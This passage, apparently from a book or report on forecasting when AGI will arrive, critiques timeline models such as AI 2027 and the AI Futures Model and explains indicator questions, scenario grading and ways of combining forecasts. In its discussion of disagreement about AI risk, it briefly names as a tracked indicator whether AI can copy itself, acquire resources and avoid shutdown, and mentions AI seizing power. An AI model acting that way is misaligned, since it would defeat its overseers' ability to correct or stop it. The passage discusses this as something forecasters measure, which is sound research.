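This makes the other inputs surprisingly unimportant. One of the two main forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six weeks, while the other, Lifland, thought ten years. Getting from 15 minutes to those horizons would take about 45 and 73 months with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, but about 29 and 37 months on the shrinking curve, before allowing for AI speeding up research. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's median date moved to 2035, but its most likely date was still in 2026.

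The original version treated the 10 percent as certain, and titotal found little evidence for it. Two different curves fitted METR's eleven data points about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal also ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI had already sped up research since 2022 by far more than the 3 to 30 percent that one of the model's own forecasters believed. Any forecaster with a model can run this check with almost no effort.

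Another complaint was about a separate version of the model. Its simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, although it seemed to use a curve fitted to scores on the RE-Bench benchmark. Lifland said the curve had informed those choices.

Lifland and Kokotajlo awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to correct several. Lifland accepted that the changes might move their median significantly. But they maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and challenged critics to build a better model. titotal declined, arguing that a precise forecast would only encourage overconfidence and that people should choose plans that work across a wide range of dates.

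Lifland replied that people can't choose such plans without at least a rough idea of how likely different dates are. He has a point, but a weighted set of simple curves can provide that rough idea. A detailed simulation adds little if its answer depends mostly on one number that nobody has measured.

### One parameter and twenty-one years

The group replaced that model at the end of 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts the automated coder and then simulates how AI would speed up later research. It calculates the effective compute that the milestone requires and projects when a company will have that much. At first, the group set the requirement using METR's time horizon.

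In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the 80 percent horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. Starting from that month's record of 1.5 hours, a simple calculation gives 12 doublings to reach three years of work, or 66 months at the old rate, and 10.4 doublings to reach one year, or 42 months at the new rate.

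The shape of the curve still mattered more. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. One of them sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate this parameter well, because the time horizon is too loosely defined. He recommends measuring something closer to the milestone, such as how much AI speeds up the work.

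### Extrapolating the speed-up

In August the group did this. Its new preferred input is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the amount of help is the uplift minus one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* first presents a simple version, which assumes that this amount doubles at regular intervals:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

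Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 now and 20 for the automated coder, with a doubling time of five months. The amount of help has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25 doublings. At five months each, they take 21 months, which runs from August 2026 to May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
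| Uplift now is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | February 2030 |
| Uplift needed is 10 | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The uplift needed is the most speculative of the three inputs, but it matters least because doubling it adds only about one doubling time. Its median in the full model is 32, but the AI Futures Project uses a lower figure here because a company could let AI do some coding tasks less efficiently than people would.

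The present uplift matters more. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4. With the same doubling time, these estimates put the automated coder anywhere from 13 to 44 months away. A better study of how much AI helps programmers now would narrow the forecast considerably.

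The evidence for the doubling time is thinner. It comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The amount of help (the excess over 1) therefore grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of two months. The AI Futures Project raised this to 3.5 months because the second survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

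The group argues that even if employees overstate the help they get, the growth rate is still accurate unless they exaggerate more over time. But the two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the first figure is a median among some of the Anthropic employees who use its coding tool most, and the second is a geometric mean. Those differences could account for part of the growth.

In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI automates more of the work, and the growth of effective compute depends on supplies of chips and researchers. The group also set the requirement for the automated coder in two other ways, one based on the time horizon and the other on the leading AI company's revenue. That revenue had grown about tenfold a year, but the forecasters assumed that growth would slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

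All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the methods share the same projections of computing power, and the same people chose the parameters for each. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views. Lifland had also seen the simple model's results before choosing his own inputs for the uplift method.

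### A model with eight parameters

Kwa's alternative, published six months earlier, has a similar structure. It tracks *f*, the share of AI research and development that AI can do. If AI does its share so fast that it takes almost no time, people have only the remaining 1 − *f* to do, and the work goes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

The speed-up is 2 when *f*, the share of the work AI can do, is 50 percent, 20 when it is 95 percent, and 100 when it is 99 percent. METR assumes that *f* was between 25 and 50 percent in January 2026, which means a speed-up between 1.33 and 2. As effective compute grows, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. In the median simulation, *f* passes 99 percent in 2032.

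The speed-up minus one equals *f* ÷ (1 − *f*), the odds that AI can do a given piece of the work. On Kwa's curve, those odds double each time effective compute grows by a fixed factor. So as long as effective compute grows at a steady rate, his model behaves like the three-parameter one, differing mainly in its doubling time.

Kwa assumes that algorithms improve fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows thirteenfold. His range for how strongly automation responds to this growth implies a doubling time of about 5 to 14 months, with 9 near the middle. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Kwa's speed-up covers all AI research, and AI may be improving faster at coding than at the rest. Even so, the doubling time is the main difference between the two models.

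The smaller model is easier to check, and Kwa chose several of its assumptions to make the date later. He says he built it in about 15 hours and doesn't put much weight on the exact date. He couldn't test it on past data because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

Kwa is more confident about his broader conclusion, that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. These are large exceptions, and the model can't estimate how likely a wall is. He defines a wall as growth in computing power and staff slowing around 2030 while companies find no new way to improve their models.

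### Adjusting the answer by judgment

None of the three August forecasters reported the full model's output unchanged. The table gives the range around each forecaster's median for the automated coder, again assuming no slowdown.

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

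Kokotajlo changed his forecast the least. He moved the date one month earlier because events had been following the *AI 2027* scenario at about three-quarters of its pace. He also narrowed the range slightly.

Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for mistakes nobody had found. He had done the same with the *AI 2027* model, choosing 2030 when the model gave December 2028. By August he thought his own figure had been closer. He also thought a shortage of training data might slow progress more than the model allowed.

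Halstead's version gave a 70 percent chance by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent, partly because the difficulty of making AI trustworthy might hold back the uplift even if the AI's technical skill kept growing.

A simulation includes only the uncertainty that its builders put in. The spread of its results usually reflects uncertainty about the inputs but assumes the equations are right. To allow for wrong equations, a forecaster can mix the model's answer with a much wider distribution. Suppose the model gives a 70 percent chance that a milestone arrives by 2030, and the wider distribution gives 30 percent. If the forecaster puts 80 percent of the weight on the model, the combined forecast is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30, or 62 percent. The forecaster chooses the weight by judgment, but other people can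 see it and dispute it.

### What changed in November 2026

An estimate from METR soon provided a test of the equations. According to Mother Jones, four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a factor that high by November had been less than 4 percent under even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's.

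This was the main reason for their new forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace a company's whole human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's median had moved there from about 2030. They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
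| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the full model's simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method applies Bayes' rule to the model. The forecasters run many simulations with different inputs, discard those that don't match the new evidence, and use the rest to predict the date. When they also required the simulations to show a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later because the remaining simulations accelerated less sharply.

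Filtering makes sense only if the model's structure is sound, and the model assigned the actual result a probability of less than 4 percent, which is a reason to doubt its structure. Suppose a forecaster was 90 percent sure of the model, and thought a factor of 1.7 had a 4 percent chance if the model was right and a 30 percent chance if it was wrong. After seeing the result, she should be only 55 percent sure of the model (0.036 ÷ 0.066). Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. The simple extrapolations, which cluster in the second half of 2027 and the first half of 2028, therefore seem a better guide than the February 2027 date.

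In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent. He thinks some people are overreacting to the METR report after failing to react to earlier signs of acceleration.

The new dates also rely heavily on an uncertain measurement. METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranges from 1.3 to 3. At the low end, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so a result of 1.2 would give forecasters little reason to move their dates.

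## Turning scenarios into questions that can be tracked

METR's estimate led several forecasters to change their dates within weeks, though no AI had yet reached the milestone they were forecasting. Forecasters can decide in advance which early events would change their forecast of a later one, and by how much. They can then turn these early events into indicator questions, which resolve before the later event is due. Scenarios, which describe possible courses of future events, are one source of good indicator questions.

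### Imagined futures and probabilities

Scenario planners usually describe several futures without assigning them probabilities. The practice grew out of nuclear strategy after the Second World War, when there was no past nuclear war to study. Herman Kahn, a physicist at the research organisation RAND, wrote imaginary case histories to give officials what he called "ersatz experience". Businesses later made the exercise more systematic. Planners pick the two most important uncertainties, take the extremes of each, and describe the four resulting futures. For AI, the two might be how fast its abilities grow and how tightly governments control it. The planners then assume each future has happened and work backwards to what could have caused it.

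Scenarios can draw attention to futures that people had ignored, but they don't show which one to prepare for. In 2020 RAND analysts offered four scenarios for China in 2050, from "triumphant" to "imploding", that together cover almost anything that could happen. Probability forecasts need narrower questions. A good forecaster can estimate the chance that a naval clash will kill two Americans by December, but an official wants to know how far China will threaten US interests over the coming decades. That broader question fails the clairvoyance test, because even someone who could see the future would have to ask what counts as a threat.

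*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021), first published in Foreign Affairs in 2020, proposed linking scenarios and forecasting with clusters of questions. For each scenario, analysts write several questions that resolve fairly soon and whose answers would make the scenario more or less likely. For a scenario in which China triumphs, the article suggests asking whether China will control the Taiwanese-held island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether China's economy will grow by more than 10 percent in 2023, and when its state television network will have a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America.

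Forecasts on a cluster of questions can provide a warning before any of the questions resolve. If good forecasters raise their estimate of the chance of a Chinese takeover of the island from 10 to 20 percent, the US Navy can act on that immediately. One such change shouldn't alter anyone's view of China in 2050, but similar changes on several unrelated questions might. People who have imagined a scenario in detail also tend to see signs of it everywhere. Writing the questions in advance, with exact resolution criteria, makes it harder to count doubtful signs as evidence.

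It is still easy to choose a poor question. One example is whether growth would exceed 10 percent in 2023. That was unlikely in all four futures, so an answer of "no" would hardly help anyone tell them apart.

In 2026 RAND and Metaculus set out a fuller procedure, Integrated Strategic Forecasting, which has five steps:

1. Analysts agree on the topic, the aims and the period with the people who will use the forecasts.
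2. They write scenarios, break each one into the forces that would drive it and the signals that would reveal those forces, and turn the signals into questions with resolution criteria. They keep the questions whose answers would teach them most.
3. They arrange the questions on a map that shows which signal and which driver each one belongs to.
4. As the forecasts change, they feed the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios. A surprising answer is a reason to rethink a scenario.
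5. They brief policymakers on the results and start again, in time with the organisation's planning cycle.

RAND illustrates this kind of breakdown with the problem of positioning NATO forces in Poland. The analysts first ask how likely Russia is to invade a Baltic state by 2027, and then how long Russia would need to rebuild its tank forces after the fighting in Ukraine ends. The AI example starts from a much vaguer question, which is what will change in AI now that people can run agents as desktop programs. Even a clairvoyant couldn't answer that, so forecasters have to rely entirely on the smaller questions. One driver might be how far businesses trust the agents, and one signal might be insurers agreeing to cover losses that agents cause. A forecaster could then estimate the chance that any of the ten largest US insurers will sell such a policy before 2028.

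RAND has also built an AI system that applies the method. According to The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*, the system gave a 20 percent chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026. No human checked the inputs or the result, and a single forecast can't show whether the procedure works.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

The hardest part of the second step is finding the questions whose answers would be most informative. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find such questions by interviewing people. The final question in their study was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as the population falling below 5,000. That question is about danger, but a forecaster could use the same kind of interview to find questions that would help predict when AGI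 will arrive.

The researchers spoke to 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, then named an event that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and that would raise this probability a lot. The interviewee then gave a new probability, assuming the event had happened, named another event for a later date, and so on. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how much an event would change the final forecast. Anyone who supplied one of the best questions would receive $1,000.

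Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events instead of duller, more likely ones. The researchers regretted not asking how likely each event was, because they needed those estimates to judge how useful each event would be to track.

They turned the suggestions into 75 questions with resolution criteria, which inevitably lost some of the original meaning. One expert had suggested the arrival of advanced AI that makes plans and understands its strategic position, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it. The final question asks whether Carlsmith will say by 2030 that he is at least 90 percent confident that such AI exists. This question has the same weakness as the AGI question that Nick Bostrom is supposed to settle.

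Eight skilled forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was. They also gave the probability of extinction if the event happened and if it didn't.

### How much an answer is worth

The value of information is how much a forecaster expects the answer to an indicator question to change a forecast. McCaslin and colleagues measure it as the expected improvement in log score, the penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Suppose that a forecaster's probability moves from *q* to *p*. The size of the change is

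D(*p*, *q*) = *p* × log₂(*p* ÷ *q*) + (1 − *p*) × log₂((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p* is the right probability, it is the average extra penalty for someone who still says *q*. It is zero when the forecast doesn't change. The forecaster calculates it for a yes and for a no, and weights each by its probability. With *U* for the later event and *c* for the indicator, that gives

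value of information = P(*c*) × D(P(*U* if *c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × D(P(*U* if not *c*), P(*U*))

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether AGI will arrive by 2035. Her indicator is whether AI agents will complete most month-long software projects without help by the end of 2028, and she gives that a 30 percent chance. If it happens, she would put AGI by 2035 at 60 percent, and if it doesn't, at 20 percent. Her forecast today should therefore be 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 32 percent. If she had been forecasting 45 percent, she would have to change at least one of her four numbers.

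A yes would raise her forecast by 28 points and a no would lower it by 12. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out, since 0.3 × 28 and 0.7 × 12 are both 8.4. This always holds for a consistent forecaster, because if she expected the answer to raise her forecast on average, she should have raised it already.

Moving from 32 to 60 percent gives a D of 0.238, and moving from 32 to 20 percent gives 0.052. The value of information is 0.3 × 0.238 + 0.7 × 0.052, or 0.108. To interpret this, she compares it with the value of learning for certain whether AGI will arrive by 2035, which is −0.32 × log₂ 0.32 − 0.68 × log₂ 0.68, or 0.904. Her indicator provides about 12 percent of that maximum.

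The table compares it with two other indicators for the same 32 percent forecast.

| Chance of a yes | AGI by 2035 if yes | AGI by 2035 if no | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| 1% | 95% | 31% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 35% | 29% | 0.3% |

The event in the second row would almost settle the matter, but it probably won't happen. Interviewees who suggest dramatic events are proposing this kind of question. The third question could easily resolve either way, but the answer would hardly matter.

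McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative about extinction. Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, theirs were on average eleven times as informative, though with so few questions this could have been chance. Nine of the 13 were more informative than every platform question.

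Even the best questions were worth far less than the 12 percent in the example. The top one, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and a feeble response to them, averaged 6.3 percent of the maximum. A question about revenue from deep learning averaged 1.7 percent. The best platform question, about whether OpenAI's project to align superintelligent AI would succeed, averaged 0.28 percent.

The comparison was not very demanding, because people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, and nobody had picked these ten for what they would reveal about extinction. The result shows that it helps to look for informative questions on purpose, but not that 24 interviews work better than one thoughtful forecaster spending an afternoon on the task. The scores also depend on eight people's guesses about how they would change their minds, some of which they made in under a minute. McCaslin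 and colleagues suggest checking, once questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters update as they said they would.

A forecaster interested in dates would need to score the questions again. Mass deaths caused by AI would reveal a lot about its dangers but perhaps little about when it will match people at office work, while revenue from AI could be informative about both.

She would also need to watch for overlapping questions. In the example above, a yes on the indicator roughly triples the odds of AGI by 2035, from 0.47 to 1.5, which raises the probability from 32 percent to 60. A yes on a second question of the same strength would triple the odds again and take her to 83 percent, but only if the second answer is separate evidence. If it concerns another test that the same agents were bound to pass, it adds almost nothing new and she should stay near 60. McCaslin and colleagues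 looked for overlap by asking their forecasters about combinations of answers to four questions at a time, which is tedious because four yes-or-no questions have sixteen possible combinations.

### Why better questions may not settle a disagreement

Two groups of forecasters who disagree could look for an early event whose outcome would bring their forecasts closer together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues organised such a search in April and May 2023 for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 AI experts who were worried about the technology and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The groups disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

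The median forecast began at 25 percent among worried participants and 0.1 percent among sceptics. After eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls, the medians were 20 and 0.12 percent. This small convergence was partly due to outside events. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

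The participants also searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously. The worried group would worry somewhat less if years of progress passed without one. Even so, the participants' forecasts implied that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5 percent.

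The gap can stay wide even if both sides learn a great deal. If a finding moves a worried forecaster from 20 to 30 percent and a sceptic from 0.1 to 1 percent, the sceptic's estimate has risen tenfold, but the two are now about nine points further apart. The two groups also mostly wanted answers to different questions. The worried participants' best questions were about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seizing power in harmful ways.

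The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Tracking progress towards the first milestone would therefore do little to settle the disagreement about the second.

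Progress in many AI capabilities also turned out to be a weak indicator for this dispute. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the AI Digest survey as a way to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview", but the survey had a similar problem: its benchmark questions didn't distinguish people with early timelines from people with late ones. If two camps give the same forecast for an indicator, the result can't be evidence for either, even if the question is carefully written.

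### Splitting a forecast by scenario

Forecasters can also give each scenario a probability and then forecast the outcome separately for each one, assuming it happens. This decomposition by scenario can show whether people disagree about how fast AI will progress or about what effects that progress would have.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used it in a survey of 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 in much the same terms as LEAP. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents judged which description a panel of experts would pick. This is the kind of question that caused the dispute over LEAP's 23 percent. The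 table gives the economists' answers.

| AI progress by 2030 | Average probability | Median forecast of yearly US growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |

Weighting each growth forecast by its probability gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or about 2.5 percent. When the economists forecast growth directly, their median was also 2.5 percent. This comparison is rough because it mixes averages with medians, but a large mismatch would have suggested that people had not thought the scenarios through.

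Even in the rapid-progress scenario, the economists' median forecast for yearly growth in the late 2040s was only 3.5 percent, compared with 5.3 percent among the AI experts.

Karger and colleagues then divided the total variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread, into four parts. These are the results for the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
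| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread is uncertainty that every economist shares. The rest is disagreement, nearly all of it about what AI would do to the economy. By contrast, the researcher Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how capable AI will become.

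The last figure is so small because rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to the economists' growth forecasts. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more, but that 13-point difference in probability changes the overall forecast by only about 0.13 points. The middle half of their forecasts for growth under rapid progress, however, ran from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

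Some of the disagreement about the economy may be about AI. Each scenario combines research, programming, creative work and robots, so two economists who both imagine "rapid" progress may be picturing different AI systems, and any resulting difference in their forecasts would be counted as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect was small, judging by the reasons people wrote down. They also excluded between 11 and 21 percent of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, because the numbers were inconsistent with each other.

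A forecaster trying to predict when AGI will arrive would learn more from a measure of the work AI can do than from economic growth, although growth figures are easy to find and widely followed. The economists' typical range for growth to 2030, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, was 1.0 to 4.0 percent overall and 1.2 to 5.5 percent under rapid progress. Growth of 3 percent is well within both ranges, so it would be weak evidence of how capable AI had become. Rosenberg and colleagues also found the near-term economic effects of AI to be a weak indicator of catastrophe.

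### Grading a story for its pace

*AI 2027* tells one story, almost month by month, rather than outlining a set of broad scenarios. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and gives figures for benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it made thirty claims, and each had an 80 percent chance of being right given that the earlier ones were right, the chance of all thirty being right would be about 0.1 percent.

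Adding details to a scenario makes it less likely, but can make it seem more believable because it becomes more vivid. Scoblic and Tetlock give the example of people who think a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause, even though the second includes the first. It would also be wrong to dismiss a scenario's ending because the whole scenario is improbable, since other events could lead to the same ending. AI could take over programming without most of the other events in *AI 2027*, for example. Overlooking such alternative routes is part of the multiple-stage fallacy.

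It is therefore more useful to ask how fast events are moving along the scenario's path. Suppose a benchmark score was 20 when the scenario was published, and the scenario predicted it would reach 60 a year later. If the real score is then 50, it has risen 30 of the predicted 40 points, or 75 percent of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August the group's estimate was 70 to 90 percent.

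A forecaster can turn a pace into a date by dividing the time an event takes in the story by the pace. An event set 20 months after the story's publication in April 2025 would take about 27 months at 75 percent of the pace and arrive in July 2027. At 60 percent, it would take about 33 months and arrive in January 2028. The group's own estimates for the automated coder are similar, mid-2027 at the faster pace and early 2028 at the slower one.

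The gap between 70 and 90 percent comes from choices the graders had to make, such as which predictions to count and how to average them. In August they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 because they were old, and left out DeepCent's computing power because they had too little data on its real counterpart. Earlier they had combined revenue, which was ahead of the scenario's prediction, with company valuations into a single mark of 80 percent.

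A grade can also fall because people revise their view of the past. Coding uplift got a much lower grade than the other measures. The AI Futures Project explains that it wrote *AI 2027* before a METR study suggested that AI was helping programmers less than they thought. The group then lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, and its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. Measured against the original figures, uplift appeared to have barely grown during 2025, although the group thinks it grew significantly.

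Some predictions are even harder to grade. In the story, China brings its AI companies together in a national effort in mid-2026, and the graders recorded this as a miss. They count public concern about AI as their largest error because the survey they chose shows no increase. But they add that AI seems much more prominent than a year ago, and wonder whether they should have chosen a different measure. They may well be right, but if forecasters can change the measure after seeing the result, their predictions will seldom be marked wrong.

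Other people have graded the same scenario differently. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a post from around the start of October 2025, judged the predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated" and progress about one month behind. One month lost in six is about 83 percent of the predicted pace, well above the 65 percent that the scenario's creators reported four months later. The creators may have graded more strictly or counted different things.

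The group has also said that the story moved faster than its members' median forecasts at the time of publication. A pace of 75 percent therefore doesn't mean those forecasts failed, and some members had expected slower progress.

The pace so far may be a poor guide to the later part of the scenario, in which AI does much of the research and progress accelerates sharply. Benchmark scores and revenues from 2025 provide little evidence about whether that will happen. A more direct indicator would be whether METR's next assessment of an AI company finds that overall progress is at least three times as fast as it would be without AI. Forecasters on both sides could write down now what they would conclude from either result.

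## Combining many forecasts into one

Forecasters who define a milestone the same way and watch the same indicators can still disagree widely. Suppose three of them give AGI a 2, 20 and 60 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Someone planning for that year would like a single number. Aggregation means combining several people's forecasts into one, usually with some kind of average.

Averaging forecasts helps because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Metaculus publishes a combined forecast for its questions, based on the median answer, with recent answers weighted more heavily. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, a 2026 Metaculus analysis, this combined forecast has ranked among the site's top ten forecasters over every two-year period since 2016.

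How much averaging helps depends on whether people make the same mistakes. Call a forecaster's error the gap between her probability and the one she would give if she had all the available evidence. Let *e* be the typical error of one forecaster, *n* the number of forecasters and *r* the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Then

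typical error of the average = *e* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

If 25 people each have a typical error of 20 percentage points and their errors are unrelated, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of 4 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average has a typical error of 14.4 points, and asking 2,500 people would only lower it to 14.1. Forecasts about AI are prone to correlated errors because so many people take their growth rate from the same METR chart. If METR's estimate is too high, averaging their forecasts won't remove the error.

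### Four answers from three forecasts

The mean of 2, 20 and 60 percent is 27 percent, and the median, the middle forecast, is 20. Another method averages the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the three forecasts become odds of 0.0204, 0.25 and 1.5. The geometric mean multiplies them together and takes the cube root:

combined odds = (0.0204 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/3) ≈ 0.197

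Dividing 0.197 by 1.197 turns these odds back into a probability of about 16 percent.

The Good Judgment Project's last adjustment was to move the combined forecast further from 50 percent, which is called extremizing. The usual method is to raise the odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, the odds fall from 0.197 to 0.087, which is a probability of about 8 percent. The table also shows what happens if one of the three people gives a more extreme answer.

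| Method | 2%, 20%, 60% | 0.02%, 20%, 60% | 2%, 20%, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | 27% | 39% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 16% | 4% | 31% |
| Geometric mean, extremized | 8% | 1% | 24% |

Each method suits a different reason for disagreement. The mean makes sense if the three people hold different theories of AI progress and one theory is right, but nobody knows which. If each theory has a one in three chance of being true, the overall probability is the mean, by the same arithmetic that combines forecasts across scenarios. The mean forecast also always gets a better Brier score than the average of the forecasters' own scores, and the gap is larger when they disagree more. If AGI arrives by 2030, the three forecasters' scores will average 0.587, while the mean forecast will score 0.528. If it doesn't, the figures will be 0.133 and 0.075. One of the forecasters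 may still score better than the mean, but nobody can tell in advance who that will be.

The median is safer if some answers may be careless, because a panelist who misreads a long question can't move it far. But a well-informed panelist who has good reason to answer 95 percent also has little effect on it.

Taking the geometric mean of odds assumes that all forecasters read the same evidence, with random errors that multiply the odds. Lowering one forecast from 2 percent to 0.02 percent is then a hundredfold change that greatly lowers the combined forecast, although it would hardly affect the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. This sensitivity is reasonable if the forecaster can tell those probabilities apart. If she typed 0.02 to mean "very unlikely", her choice of decimal places has cut the combined forecast from 16 percent to 4 percent. A single forecast of zero would make the combined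 forecast zero.

### When to extremize

Extremizing assumes that people hold separate pieces of evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts each watch one flip and then forecast the next. By Laplace's rule, an expert who sees heads should give heads a 2 in 3 chance.

If both experts watched the same flip, they have only one piece of evidence, and the right combined forecast is still 2 in 3. If they watched different flips and both came up heads, Laplace's rule gives 3 in 4. Averaging their forecasts gives 2 in 3 either way. Getting from there to 3 in 4 means raising the odds from 2 to 3, which takes a power of about 1.6. The less the experts' evidence overlaps, the more extremizing is appropriate.

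People who talk to each other share most of their evidence. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, because its members know a lot and work together. People who forecast AGI also share much of their evidence, even if they have never met, since they read the same benchmark results and company announcements. Extremizing their average forecast with a power of 1.5 would count that evidence more than once.

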